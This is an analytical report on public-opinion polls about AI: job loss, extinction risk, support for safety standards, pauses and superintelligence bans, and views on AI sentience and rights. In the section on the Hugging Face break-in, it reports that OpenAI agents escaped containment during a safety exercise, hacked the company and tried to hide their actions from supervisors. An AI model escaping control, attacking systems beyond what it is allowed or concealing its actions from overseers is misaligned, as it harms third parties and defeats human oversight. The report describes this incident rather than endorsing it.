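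Voting may be different, because Americans have often voted on how they think the national economy is doing more than on their own finances, so the larger and vaguer fear could still affect elections. Even among workers, having their jobs become obsolete is not the leading worry. Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a Russian state agency's Chinese-language summary of the August poll, reports Gallup's finding that 33% worried about cuts to their benefits, 24% about being laid off and 21% about cuts to their pay or hours.

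### Who is more worried

Younger workers are more anxious about their own jobs than older workers. In Gallup's August poll, 34% of those aged 18 to 44 feared their jobs would become obsolete, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over.

Until 2021, workers without a degree worried more than college graduates that technology would make their jobs obsolete, as one would expect if "technology" meant factory robots and self-service tills. The gap closed as the share of college-educated workers with this fear rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, HR Dive reports. ChatGPT, which can draft a memo or a piece of code, came out between the two polls. In the latest increase, worry rose among workers both with and without degrees, according to *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), from the Malaysian broadcaster Astro Awani.

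Women are more pessimistic than men about how AI will affect them personally. In the February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men*, 33% of women expected a bad effect and 17% a good one. Men were about evenly split, with 27% expecting a bad effect and 29% a good one.

Republicans and Democrats have moved apart over whom to trust with AI. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. By February 2026, Democrats were the less confident party, with 74% lacking confidence compared with 61% of Republicans. The parties were level in 2024 on whether US companies would develop AI responsibly, but 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats now doubt that they will. A Republican president replaced a Democratic one between the two surveys, so many of these answers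 probably reflect opinions of the people in charge more than of the technology.

Any reassurance people get from becoming familiar with AI has not been enough to offset whatever else is making them more worried. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* suggests familiarity as a possible reason why younger people in its May 2026 poll were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. Gallup's Bentley survey also found under-30s slightly less likely than average to expect them (75% against 79%), but Pew found under-30s about as likely as middle-aged people to do so, and more likely than over-65s. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet opinion of AI has worsened fastest among the youngest. Sanders (2026) reports that frequent use of AI and alarm about being replaced have risen together among workers.

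### Outside the United States

Americans are more concerned about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 25-country survey from early 2025, found that 34% of adults in the median country were more concerned than excited. About half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea, the lowest figure. Older people were more concerned than younger people in 18 of the 25 countries, though this pattern no longer holds in the United States.

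*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents a larger Pew survey, covering 37 countries. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), a median of 46% expected fewer jobs, well below the 71% in the United States, and a median of 25% were not sure. In Nigeria, people split almost evenly between expecting more jobs (27%) and fewer (26%). In many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect losses, largely because poorer and less-educated people were more often unsure. Part of the lower concern in those countries therefore reflects people having no opinion.

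South Korea shows that expecting AI to reduce jobs is only loosely tied to general concern about it. The country had the lowest concern of any in the 2025 survey, but in 2026 it tied with Australia for the highest share of people expecting fewer jobs, at 76%. Many Koreans apparently expect AI to take jobs but don't dread having it in their daily lives.

Gallup also polled 37 countries and published apparently opposite results within a week of Pew's. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of them, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. In Pew's survey, Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. The word "excited" probably explains some of the difference, since a person can feel positive about a tool that saves an hour a week without being excited about it. Both organisations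 find more worry in rich countries, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) singles out Western ones.

Gallup's poll also suggests that people outside the United States are more hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives than on their country. Among adults who had heard of AI, majorities in 25 countries expected it to improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expected it to be good for their country.

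*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, collected between late 2022 and early 2026 for the International Social Survey Programme, a long-running academic collaboration. On average, 60% were worried that machines, computer programmes and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. The figure was 43% in Finland, 68% in the United States and 82% in the Philippines, though national averages can exaggerate how much people in different countries differ. On daily life, 57% said they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, and about half said the same about having a robot operate on them.

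Bautista and colleagues calculate that differences between countries account for only 5% to 7% of the variation in these attitudes, with the rest lying between people in the same country. An American and a Finn picked at random would differ on whether they were worried about jobs about 53% of the time, compared with about 44% for two Americans.

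## How many people fear for humanity, and what do they want done?

In September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same month, about eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But when the magazine The Argument polled voters, only 27% called human extinction from AI likely.

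### Could, likely and important

All three figures can be right without respondents contradicting themselves, because concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. People who don't expect a house fire still buy smoke alarms. Suppose that 27% of people put the chance of extinction from AI above 50%, 46% put it between 1% and 50%, and 27% put it below 1%. If everyone above 1% says they are concerned, and only those above 50% say extinction is likely, pollsters will find 73% concerned and 27% calling it likely. This breakdown is invented, and the real polls covered slightly different groups (all adults in one case, voters in the other).

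Some people who build AI hold a view in that middle range. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Someone who put the chance at 15% could be very concerned and still have to tell a pollster that extinction was unlikely.

Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten", is also easy to agree with, because a person can expect humanity to face a threat and survive it. In 2023, YouGov asked more starkly about the end of the human race, and 43% to 46% of respondents were concerned.

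AP-NORC's question about human control doesn't measure belief in extinction. Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, might think talk of extinction is silly and still want a person, not a program, to decide whether her mother gets a hospital bed. Respondents also rate each goal separately, so they can call every goal important without choosing between them. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about as many people gave a high rating to protecting workers as to human control, and that most gave one to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth. About half rated promoting innovation highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China.

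In a poll for the news outlet Politico, the share of Americans who see a serious danger to humanity from AI depends on which answers are counted. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online on 13–15 September about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant, 26% called it moderate, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. A reporter could truthfully write that 17%, 37% or 63% of Americans see a serious danger. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, used the widest group, but it is a majority only if it includes people who called the risk moderate, and "terrified" overstates their answer.

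The 17% is hard to take literally, because it would mean that more than 40 million adults think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Some respondents may have meant that AI almost certainly *could*, which is a much weaker claim, and others may have picked the top answer to show alarm.

### Bad people or runaway machines

People who fear for humanity fear different things. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen.

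More than a third of Americans may fear AI acting on its own, because the question made people rank two fears and a person can hold both. When pollsters ask about that danger separately, most people say it worries them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll from the same month, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

"Humans" could also mean a terrorist who wants help with a virus, a government that spies on its citizens, or the head of an AI company who releases a product too early. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so some of the 52% may have been thinking of them. If so, the gap between fear of misuse and fear of runaway AI is smaller than it looks, because AI could escape control through a company's carelessness.

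Other pollsters have blurred the two dangers. In September 2025, Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether AI "could be used" in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" to develop weapons or blackmail users. Among respondents, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. In the first example a person builds the weapon, but a respondent could read the second as something the AI does unprompted.

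Rules about who may use a model, and for what, address misuse, but someone who expects the machine itself to escape human control has more reason to want nobody to build it.

### Standards, tests, pauses and bans

Support varies widely between policies, and just as widely for a single policy when the pollster changes the alternative. The clearest evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on an opt-in survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, but it published its full question wording and tested several policies against more than one alternative.

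| Policy | Poll (2026) | In favour | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 86% | 9% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | AI Policy Institute, June | 71% | 13% |
| A pause, or continuing for the benefits | Politico, in The Express Tribune, September | 48% | 31% |
| Stopping until safety can be evaluated, with slowing down also offered | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 30% | 47% (slow down) |
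| A pause plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September | 68% | 25% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June | 63% | 17% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or required standards | AI Policy Institute, June | 21% | 66% |

The last two rows concern the same ban, on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to having no rules by more than three to one, but preferred safety standards to the ban by about the same ratio. The institute concludes that voters who chose the ban were mostly rejecting an unregulated industry, and this seems right. A legislator who saw only the 63% would badly misjudge what voters wanted.

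The institute's figures for standards are probably too high because the question's wording favored them. The standards option was described as stopping AI from helping anyone make biological weapons or evading human control, while the "no regulation" option left users responsible for any crimes. Only 8% chose no regulation. The institute's plainer question about testing before release is a better guide to public opinion.

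In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported standards "even if it slows down AI development". Most respondents already wanted slower development, so the condition was not a drawback for them and the question was a less demanding test than it appears. Offered four options on pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, for a total of 77%. The other 23% chose one of the remaining two options or none.

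A harder question would name something people would mind losing. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that came closer to this by raising competition with China. Eight in ten registered voters still preferred careful development, while two in ten wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The word "careful" makes the first option more appealing, but the margin is wide enough that considerable rewording would not reverse the result.

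Far fewer people support stopping AI development than slowing it. A September CBS News poll also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. More people choose a pause when it is the only alternative to carrying on, as in Politico's poll, where 48% did. That is lower than the 51% to 69% who backed a six-month pause in 2023, but support hasn't necessarily fallen, because the questions differed. Politico set no time limit, described AI as already "good enough", and weighed the pause against the benefits of more advanced systems.

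### Banning superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. The communications firm Bryson Gillette used roughly that definition when it surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September. Of those voters, 58% opposed companies building superintelligence and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

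The higher figure of 68% comes from a question by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the bill's two main parts, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI until a federal regulator has written safety rules. Voters had to accept or reject the whole package even if they favored only one part, so the 68% does not measure support for either part alone.

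Adding a condition greatly increases support. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. People who want superintelligence soon and people who never want it can both agree with that. The question also used an agree-disagree format, so some people's tendency to agree with any statement will have raised the figure somewhat.

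Opposition to smarter-than-human AI was already widespread in 2023. In the AIMS supplement of mid-2023, Pauketat and colleagues found that 63% supported banning the development of "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". Counting people with no opinion would lower that to about 54%, if they were as common as in 2021. PC Gamer reported in *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* that 63% of the 1,118 voters in a September 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute favoured regulation to prevent superintelligence.

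In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. PulseAugur's *US adults favor strong AI regulation, pause on superhuman systems* reports that 64% thought nobody should develop AI at or above human level until its makers could prove it safe and controllable. Advocacy groups paid for several of these polls, and the wordings differ too much to show a trend. Still, in every poll over three years, at least half of those with an opinion favoured some kind of block.

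### Party, age and trust

Republicans and Democrats agree more about regulating AI than about how alarmed to be. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. But 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. Similarly, 58% of Kamala Harris's voters supported the pause Politico asked about, compared with 44% of Donald Trump's.

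Most Democrats and Republicans are concerned about AI, and the parties differ most in how strongly. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a spring poll of 1,397 adults, found that 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were concerned about AI in general, but 49% of Democrats were *very* concerned, compared with 28% of Republicans.

Polls disagree about whether young people are less worried about AI, and the results seem to depend on how the pollsters found their respondents. The AI Policy Institute, using volunteers, found that only 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026), which also uses online panels, found that younger people were more optimistic about AI than older people. Pollsters who sample at random have not found young people to be much less worried.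 Pew's figures for the youngest and oldest adults in June were only 4 points apart, Quinnipiac's telephone poll found similar levels of concern in Gen Z and among baby boomers, and AP-NORC found more worry about AI's pace among people under 30 than among those over 60. Young people who sign up for online surveys may like technology more than other young people do, in which case opt-in polls understate how worried young people are.

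Voters prefer government-led safety standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24% in the AI Policy Institute's poll, even though many people trust neither party on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Only about half of each party's own supporters thought their party was better on it. Trump's handling of AI drew 31% approval and 67% disapproval.

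Support for regulation is also common outside the United States. In a late 2024 survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, 72% of British adults said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. In a 2024 Eurobarometer, 84% of people in the European Union agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. The main difference is that Americans have less trust in their own country's ability to regulate AI effectively. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 44% of Americans had this trust, compared with a median of 55% across the countries. These surveys concern everyday uses of AI, so they are poor evidence on whether Europeans share the American fear for human survival.

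### Did the Hugging Face break-in change minds?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide their actions from the people supervising them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited the attack when he announced his bill in September. The attack seems more likely than most events to turn a distant worry about AI into a present one.

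Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after: will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life?

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The big rise in the "more harm" share came in the year before the break-in. Between March and September the share fell by 2 points, well within the margin of error. The earlier rise came only partly from people making up their minds. Among those with an opinion, the share expecting more harm also rose, from 54% to 62%, and was 61% in September.

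Views on the pace of AI also show no sign of a large shift. Blue Rose found 57% saying "too fast" in March and AP-NORC found 64% in September, but 15% of Blue Rose's respondents were not sure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll gave an opinion. Without the unsure, the figures are 67% and 65%. The comparison can't rule out a small shift, because the two pollsters used different kinds of panel.

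The break-in may still have affected public opinion. A question about day-to-day life is poorly suited to detecting that effect, since an attack on a company that most people have never heard of doesn't change their daily routine. It could have made people more afraid for humanity without changing their view of chatbots and school essays. Concern was also already high, with 84% of voters agreeing in June that the risk of losing control of AI was serious. Any rise in September could have come from other warnings. An Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown the day before Politico's poll began.

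Over a longer period, fear for human survival does seem to have grown. The poll most comparable to Quinnipiac's is Monmouth's from January 2023. Both sampled by telephone and asked about what AI could do. Monmouth found 55% worried, including 25% very worried, while Quinnipiac found 73% concerned. "Concerned" is milder than "worried", which would account for some of the 18-point difference, but probably not all of it, because the share choosing "very" also rose by 13 points. The growth could have come at any time in the three and a half years between the polls.

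## Do people think machines can feel, and what do they think is owed to them?

As Americans have grown more worried about AI, fewer agree that sentient AIs deserve respect. The share fell from 75% in 2021 to 64% in November 2026, according to the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). Support for a global ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% to 69% over the same period. Yet the share who think some AI is already sentient barely changed, from 18% to 17%.

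These figures come from AIMS, whose researchers put 86 questions to a new sample of roughly 1,100 to 1,350 American adults in 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. Their definition of "robots/AIs" includes virtual copies of human brains as well as robots and computer programs, so some respondents may picture something much closer to a person than a chatbot. Because each wave has new respondents, AIMS can show whether public opinion as a whole has changed, but not whether any one person would give the same answer twice.

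### Could a machine ever feel?

People are most often unsure whether AI could ever be sentient. In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues found that 40% of Americans were not sure, 35% thought it could one day be sentient, and 25% thought it never could.

The median forecast in 2023 was that AI would be sentient in five years, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), but this does not mean that most people expected it by then. The median leaves out everyone who answered "never", and it counts people who think AI is already sentient as forecasting zero years. If 25 people in 100 say never, the median describes the other 75, and only half of those, about 38 people, expect sentient AI within five years.

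The median forecast in 2021 was ten years. Pauketat and colleagues did not find the change statistically significant, although Anthis and colleagues describe the forecasts as getting shorter. People tend to guess round numbers of years, so a median can jump from ten to five when only a few people change their answer.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, compared the forecasts of 825 US adults with those of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In the survey, conducted in May 2024, they asked about "subjective experience", meaning the ability to experience the world from a single point of view. This is broader than sentience because it covers seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain, so a machine might in principle have the experience of seeing red without feeling pleasure or pain.

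| Median estimate | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that no AI ever will | 10% | 25% |

Overall, the two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly, but the public gave more weight to "never". This agreement is weak evidence that the public is right, because publishing papers on machine learning doesn't make someone an expert on consciousness.

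Other respondents in the same study named the year by which AI would have a given chance of subjective experience. The public's median year for a 90% chance was 2075, although people asked about fixed dates put the chance at only 60% by 2100. Part of the reason for this gap is that people naming a year could not answer "never", and Dreksler and colleagues regard the named-year forecasts as less reliable. Even so, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050, more than 20 years later than the 2023 AIMS median implies. The two surveys asked different questions, but their answers would probably not be two decades apart if the public had a settled view.

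Most of the public also thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book, while no more than half of the researchers thought so for any task on the list. If an AI seems to do such work well, people who hold the public's view have to give it up, deny that the work is good, or conclude that the AI feels something. So far, few Americans seem to have concluded that AI feels anything.

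### Do today's machines feel?

The share of AIMS respondents who think some existing AI is sentient was 18% in 2021, 19% in 2023, and 17% in both 2024 and 2026. It stayed flat while chatbots went from a curiosity to a work tool. The 2023 result is the source of the frequent claim that one in five Americans believes sentient AI already exists.

The AIMS results are compatible with an early study of ChatGPT that seemed to find far more belief. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 US residents to rate how far ChatGPT was capable of having experiences. About two-thirds gave a rating above the lowest point on the scale, and people who used ChatGPT more gave higher ratings. Someone who sees a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels something would be among the two-thirds, but would probably answer "no" or "not sure" to AIMS.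 The public's median estimate in the comparison with AI researchers was 5%. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it records first impressions of a chatbot several generations old.

There is less international evidence. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, surveys people in about 70 countries through an online discussion system. CIP's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* reports that 36.3% of respondents had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* appears to turn this finding into the claim that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious.

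The question doesn't support that claim. It combines understanding feelings with having them, so someone can say yes because a chatbot understood that they were upset, without thinking that the chatbot was upset. Americans seem to separate the two. When Pauketat and colleagues analysed which abilities people attributed to language models in 2023, being friendly and understanding human values went together with thinking rationally, while having feelings formed a separate group. The question also uses the word "seemed", so someone could say yes without believing that the chatbot had feelings.

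CIP found large differences between cultures. Between 93% and 100% of participants in Arabic-speaking regions agreed that AI would always be a machine to them and that they did not believe it was conscious, compared with 19% to 22% in Southern Europe. There is probably some difference, but its size is doubtful. Just over 6,000 people took part across seven rounds, an average of roughly 900 a round or about a dozen per country, and a result of 100% usually means that a group was small.

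CIP also says that people increasingly perceive consciousness in AI, and *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a review paper, describes a growing readiness to attribute consciousness to current technology. But in the latest American data, the Sentience Institute reports that people's ratings of emotion and feeling in AI rose between 2021 and 2023, then fell back to their 2021 level by 2026.

### What would people owe a machine that felt?

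Answers to the AIMS questions about how to treat sentient AIs have become less sympathetic since 2021. The 2026 moral circle figure comes from *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026).

| AIMS statement | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some existing AI is sentient | 18% | 17% |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| Sentient AIs belong in the moral circle | 48% | 37% |
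| Supports welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
| Supports a global ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 69% |

By 2023, agreement on respect had already fallen to 71%. Support for legal rights fell from 38% that year to 31% in 2026. All of these changes except the one on existing AI are larger than the 4 or 5 points that chance might produce between two random samples of this size.

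The loss of sympathy may still be smaller than it looks, because the percentages on treatment leave out people with no opinion. Counting them at their average rate brought the 75% for respect in 2021 down to 62% of all respondents, which leaves 21% who disagreed. Now suppose that by 2026 only 3% had no opinion, and that everyone who had made up their mind had come down against respect. Agreement would be

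62 ÷ (62 + 35) = 64%

which is the published figure, without a single supporter having changed sides. That is an extreme case, since some of the newly decided would surely have agreed. But after five years of constant news about AI, it would be surprising if the undecided group had not shrunk at all.

Gault's article attributes the souring to people interacting more with AI. The AIMS data don't support this for individuals. In 2024, people who used AI more, or read and watched more about it, tended to show more moral concern for it. Fear is a better explanation, because it tends to go with less concern for AI, as the 2023 supplement showed, and the sense of threat has risen as concern has fallen. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, also mentions data centres, job losses and "slop", the flood of low-quality AI content. People may be bringing these complaints about today's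 products and the companies that make them to questions about a machine that does not yet exist.

### Protection, rights and personhood

People are less willing to grant AI protections and rights that more closely resemble those humans have. Dreksler and colleagues asked people to imagine being confident that an AI had subjective experience. More agreed than disagreed that it should be respected, protected by law and cared for like a pet. Support was lowest for autonomy and for civil and political rights such as voting and citizenship. The public split almost evenly on "computing rights" such as access to energy and updates, with 49% in support, compared with 35% of AI researchers. Both groups strongly agreed that such an AI should have duties, including honesty and accountability for its actions.

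In the fullest study of legal protection, *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 US adults, recruited through Prolific, to rate from 0 to 100 how much the law protects the welfare of nine groups and how much it should. They also asked which groups include at least some "persons" and which should be able to bring a lawsuit.

| Group | Protection now (0–100) | Protection wanted (0–100) | Includes some persons | Should be able to sue |
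|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| Non-human animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| People more than 100 years from now | 25 | 63 | 62% | 41% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |

Sentient AI came last on personhood and on the right to sue, and only corporations scored lower on how much protection people wanted. People wanted sentient AI to have about twice the protection they thought it had, and Martínez and Winter suggest that people may therefore see it as more neglected than other neglected groups. That interpretation depends on using a ratio, which tends to be large when the starting figure is small. In points, the gap between the protection people wanted and the protection they thought existed was 26 for sentient AI, 32 for animals, 38 for people in the distant future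 and over 40 for the environment.

No sentient AI existed, so no law protected it, and an informed answer would have been close to zero. The starting average of 24 suggests that many respondents were choosing a fairly low number for something they had never considered.

Even so, the result on legal status fits well with AIMS. Martínez and Winter included everyone in their percentages, even people who answered "it depends" or said they didn't know enough. If AIMS did the same, and 17% had no opinion, its 38% for legal rights in 2023 would become about 32%. Despite their different samples and wording, both surveys therefore indicate that roughly a third of Americans would have given a sentient machine some legal standing, at least before the recent decline.

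Wording matters more when a question presupposes its answer. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, about half of respondents agreed that if a language model developed the capacity to suffer, "we must respect their personhood". This phrase assumes that the model has personhood, so respondents could only decide whether to respect it.

### How easily people change their minds

*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima et al., 2020) tested how firm such views are. The researchers asked 1,270 online users about 11 rights that future machines might have. Participants mostly opposed these rights but favoured protecting machines from cruel treatment. The researchers then gave some participants examples of non-human entities that the law already treats as persons, such as companies. The examples changed the views of 16.6% of those who had opposed personhood for AI.

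A shift of that size can noticeably change a poll's result. If 70 people in 100 are opposed and 30 are in favour, moving 16.6% of the opponents leaves about 58 against and 42 in favour. But five out of six opponents did not move, so the opposition was not merely superficial. Some people also change their answer whenever a researcher asks twice, and some give the answer they think the researcher wants.

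The people who changed their answers may have been learning what "person" means in law. The legal term covers anything that can hold rights and duties, which is why a company can own a building. Most people use the word differently, and only 54% of Martínez and Winter's respondents accepted that corporations include any persons, though American law has long treated them as such. It is reasonable for an opponent to change their answer after learning this, but it also means that their earlier "no" was partly an answer to a different question, whether a computer is a human being. A single fact changed their answers, and in a real campaign the other side would present facts too.

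### Three figures for one ban

Two different figures are cited for the share of Americans who wanted to ban the development of sentient AI in 2023, both correct and both from the AIMS survey. In the main wave, from April to June, 61.5% of those with an opinion supported a global ban. In the supplement, which finished in July, 69.5% did. Both used the same statement and similar recruitment. If these had been random samples, chance would explain a gap of up to a little over 4 points, but not 8.

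The surrounding questions are the most likely cause. Respondents in the main wave read a long series of statements about how people should treat sentient AIs, while the supplement dealt mostly with extinction, human control and regulation. Pauketat and colleagues reused some statements partly to compare the effects of moral and safety contexts. People who have just been thinking about AI's dangers seem more willing to ban a form of it. The main-wave figure of 62% is the right one to compare with 58% in 2021, 66% in 2024 and 69% in 2026.

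Dreksler and colleagues found much lower support for a government ban on AI with subjective experience, with 31% of the public agreeing and 41% disagreeing. Leaving out everyone else, as AIMS does, puts support at 43%, which is 23 points below the AIMS figure from later the same year. The two surveys used different terms and samples, but Dreksler and colleagues also let respondents endorse milder measures, and 66% wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately. When asked whether *developers* should never choose to build them, 41% agreed and 31% disagreed. Some people apparently want developers not to build these systems but don't want governments to ban them.

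### Wanting rights and a ban

People can consistently say that sentient AIs deserve respect and that nobody should be allowed to make them. Someone can likewise oppose breeding dogs with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe, and still insist that the ones already born get a vet. How a being should be treated if it exists is a separate question from whether it should be created. The first view can even support the second, because if a sentient machine would have serious claims on us that we are unlikely to honour, that is a reason not to build one. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) recommends against intentionally building conscious AI and also discusses provisional legal protections for it. The worst outcome, in the paper's assessment, is a society that has conscious machines and wrongly believes that they feel nothing.

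Showing that a position is coherent does not show that many people hold it. In 2023, 71% favoured respect and 62% favoured a ban. Treating these as shares of the same group, at least

71 + 62 − 100 = 33%

must have favoured both. If people with no opinion count, at 2021 rates, the guaranteed overlap shrinks to a little over a tenth. For legal rights there is no guaranteed overlap at all, since 38% and 62% add up to 100%. Every supporter of legal rights could have been an opponent of the ban.

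The correlations suggest that many were. In the 2023 supplement, people who favoured bans on sentient AI and on combining humans with machines tended to show less concern for the treatment of AIs. People who supported a bill of rights for sentient AIs tended to see less risk from AI. If people mainly wanted a ban to spare machines from suffering, we would expect the opposite correlations. Fear explains them better. Dreksler and colleagues found that 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, while 14% disagreed. Tom, the invented illustrator, might support a ban on sentient AI because he would support a ban on almost any AI.

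One reading of these results is that the public is being cautious. People don't know whether machines can feel, so they would rather nobody made one that could, and if somebody does, they would rather nobody were cruel to it. The Sentience Institute interprets its 2023 results in roughly this way, as showing a public that wants caution but is not indifferent to the interests of AIs. This reading fits with the fact that people don't demand certainty. On average, they said they would need to be about 62% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration.

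The other reading is that respondents are mostly agreeing with whatever sounds decent or safe, without having thought about the matter before. The answers that change with the surrounding questions, the score of 24 for laws that don't exist, and forecasts two decades apart all support this reading. But it can't fully explain the results. People who agree with everything would make support for a ban and support for rights rise together, whereas in AIMS one falls as the other rises. Some real attitude, for or against AI, must be strong enough to outweigh the tendency to agree.

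People's answers are most likely a mixture of genuine attitudes and opinions formed during the survey. Dislike of cruelty to machines seems genuine, since it appears even in Lima and colleagues' study, where people rejected most other rights for machines. Unease about creating machines that can feel also seems genuine. Views on personhood, welfare standards and the exact scope of a ban look much more like answers that people worked out as they were asked, guided by how they already felt about AI. The steady 17% who think some AI is sentient could be a stable group of believers or a changing set of people who happened to say yes that day.

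## How important is AI to the people who say they are worried?

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27% told the magazine The Argument that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two top issues. Jain (2026) presents the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The title is unfair to these voters, because someone who can name only two issues can care about AI and still choose more pressing problems, such as overdue rent.

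The two answers have surprisingly little to do with each other. Exactly 25% of voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and put AI in. As a share of the people who expect extinction, that is

2 ÷ 27 = 7%

Among everyone else, 4 in 73 put AI in their top two, or about 5%. Rounding alone could produce that difference. The same figures imply that about two-thirds of the voters who made AI a top issue did not think it likely to end humanity. They presumably had other reasons, such as jobs or data centres.

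### Why so few people rank it

Discussing the results, Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Jain compares this to the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Polls had not shown how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened, and then, in Jain's words, "opinion just collapsed". Pew's polls that year showed a change in the importance of the issue, not in how many Americans wanted abortion to be legal, but that still fits Jain's argument fairly well.

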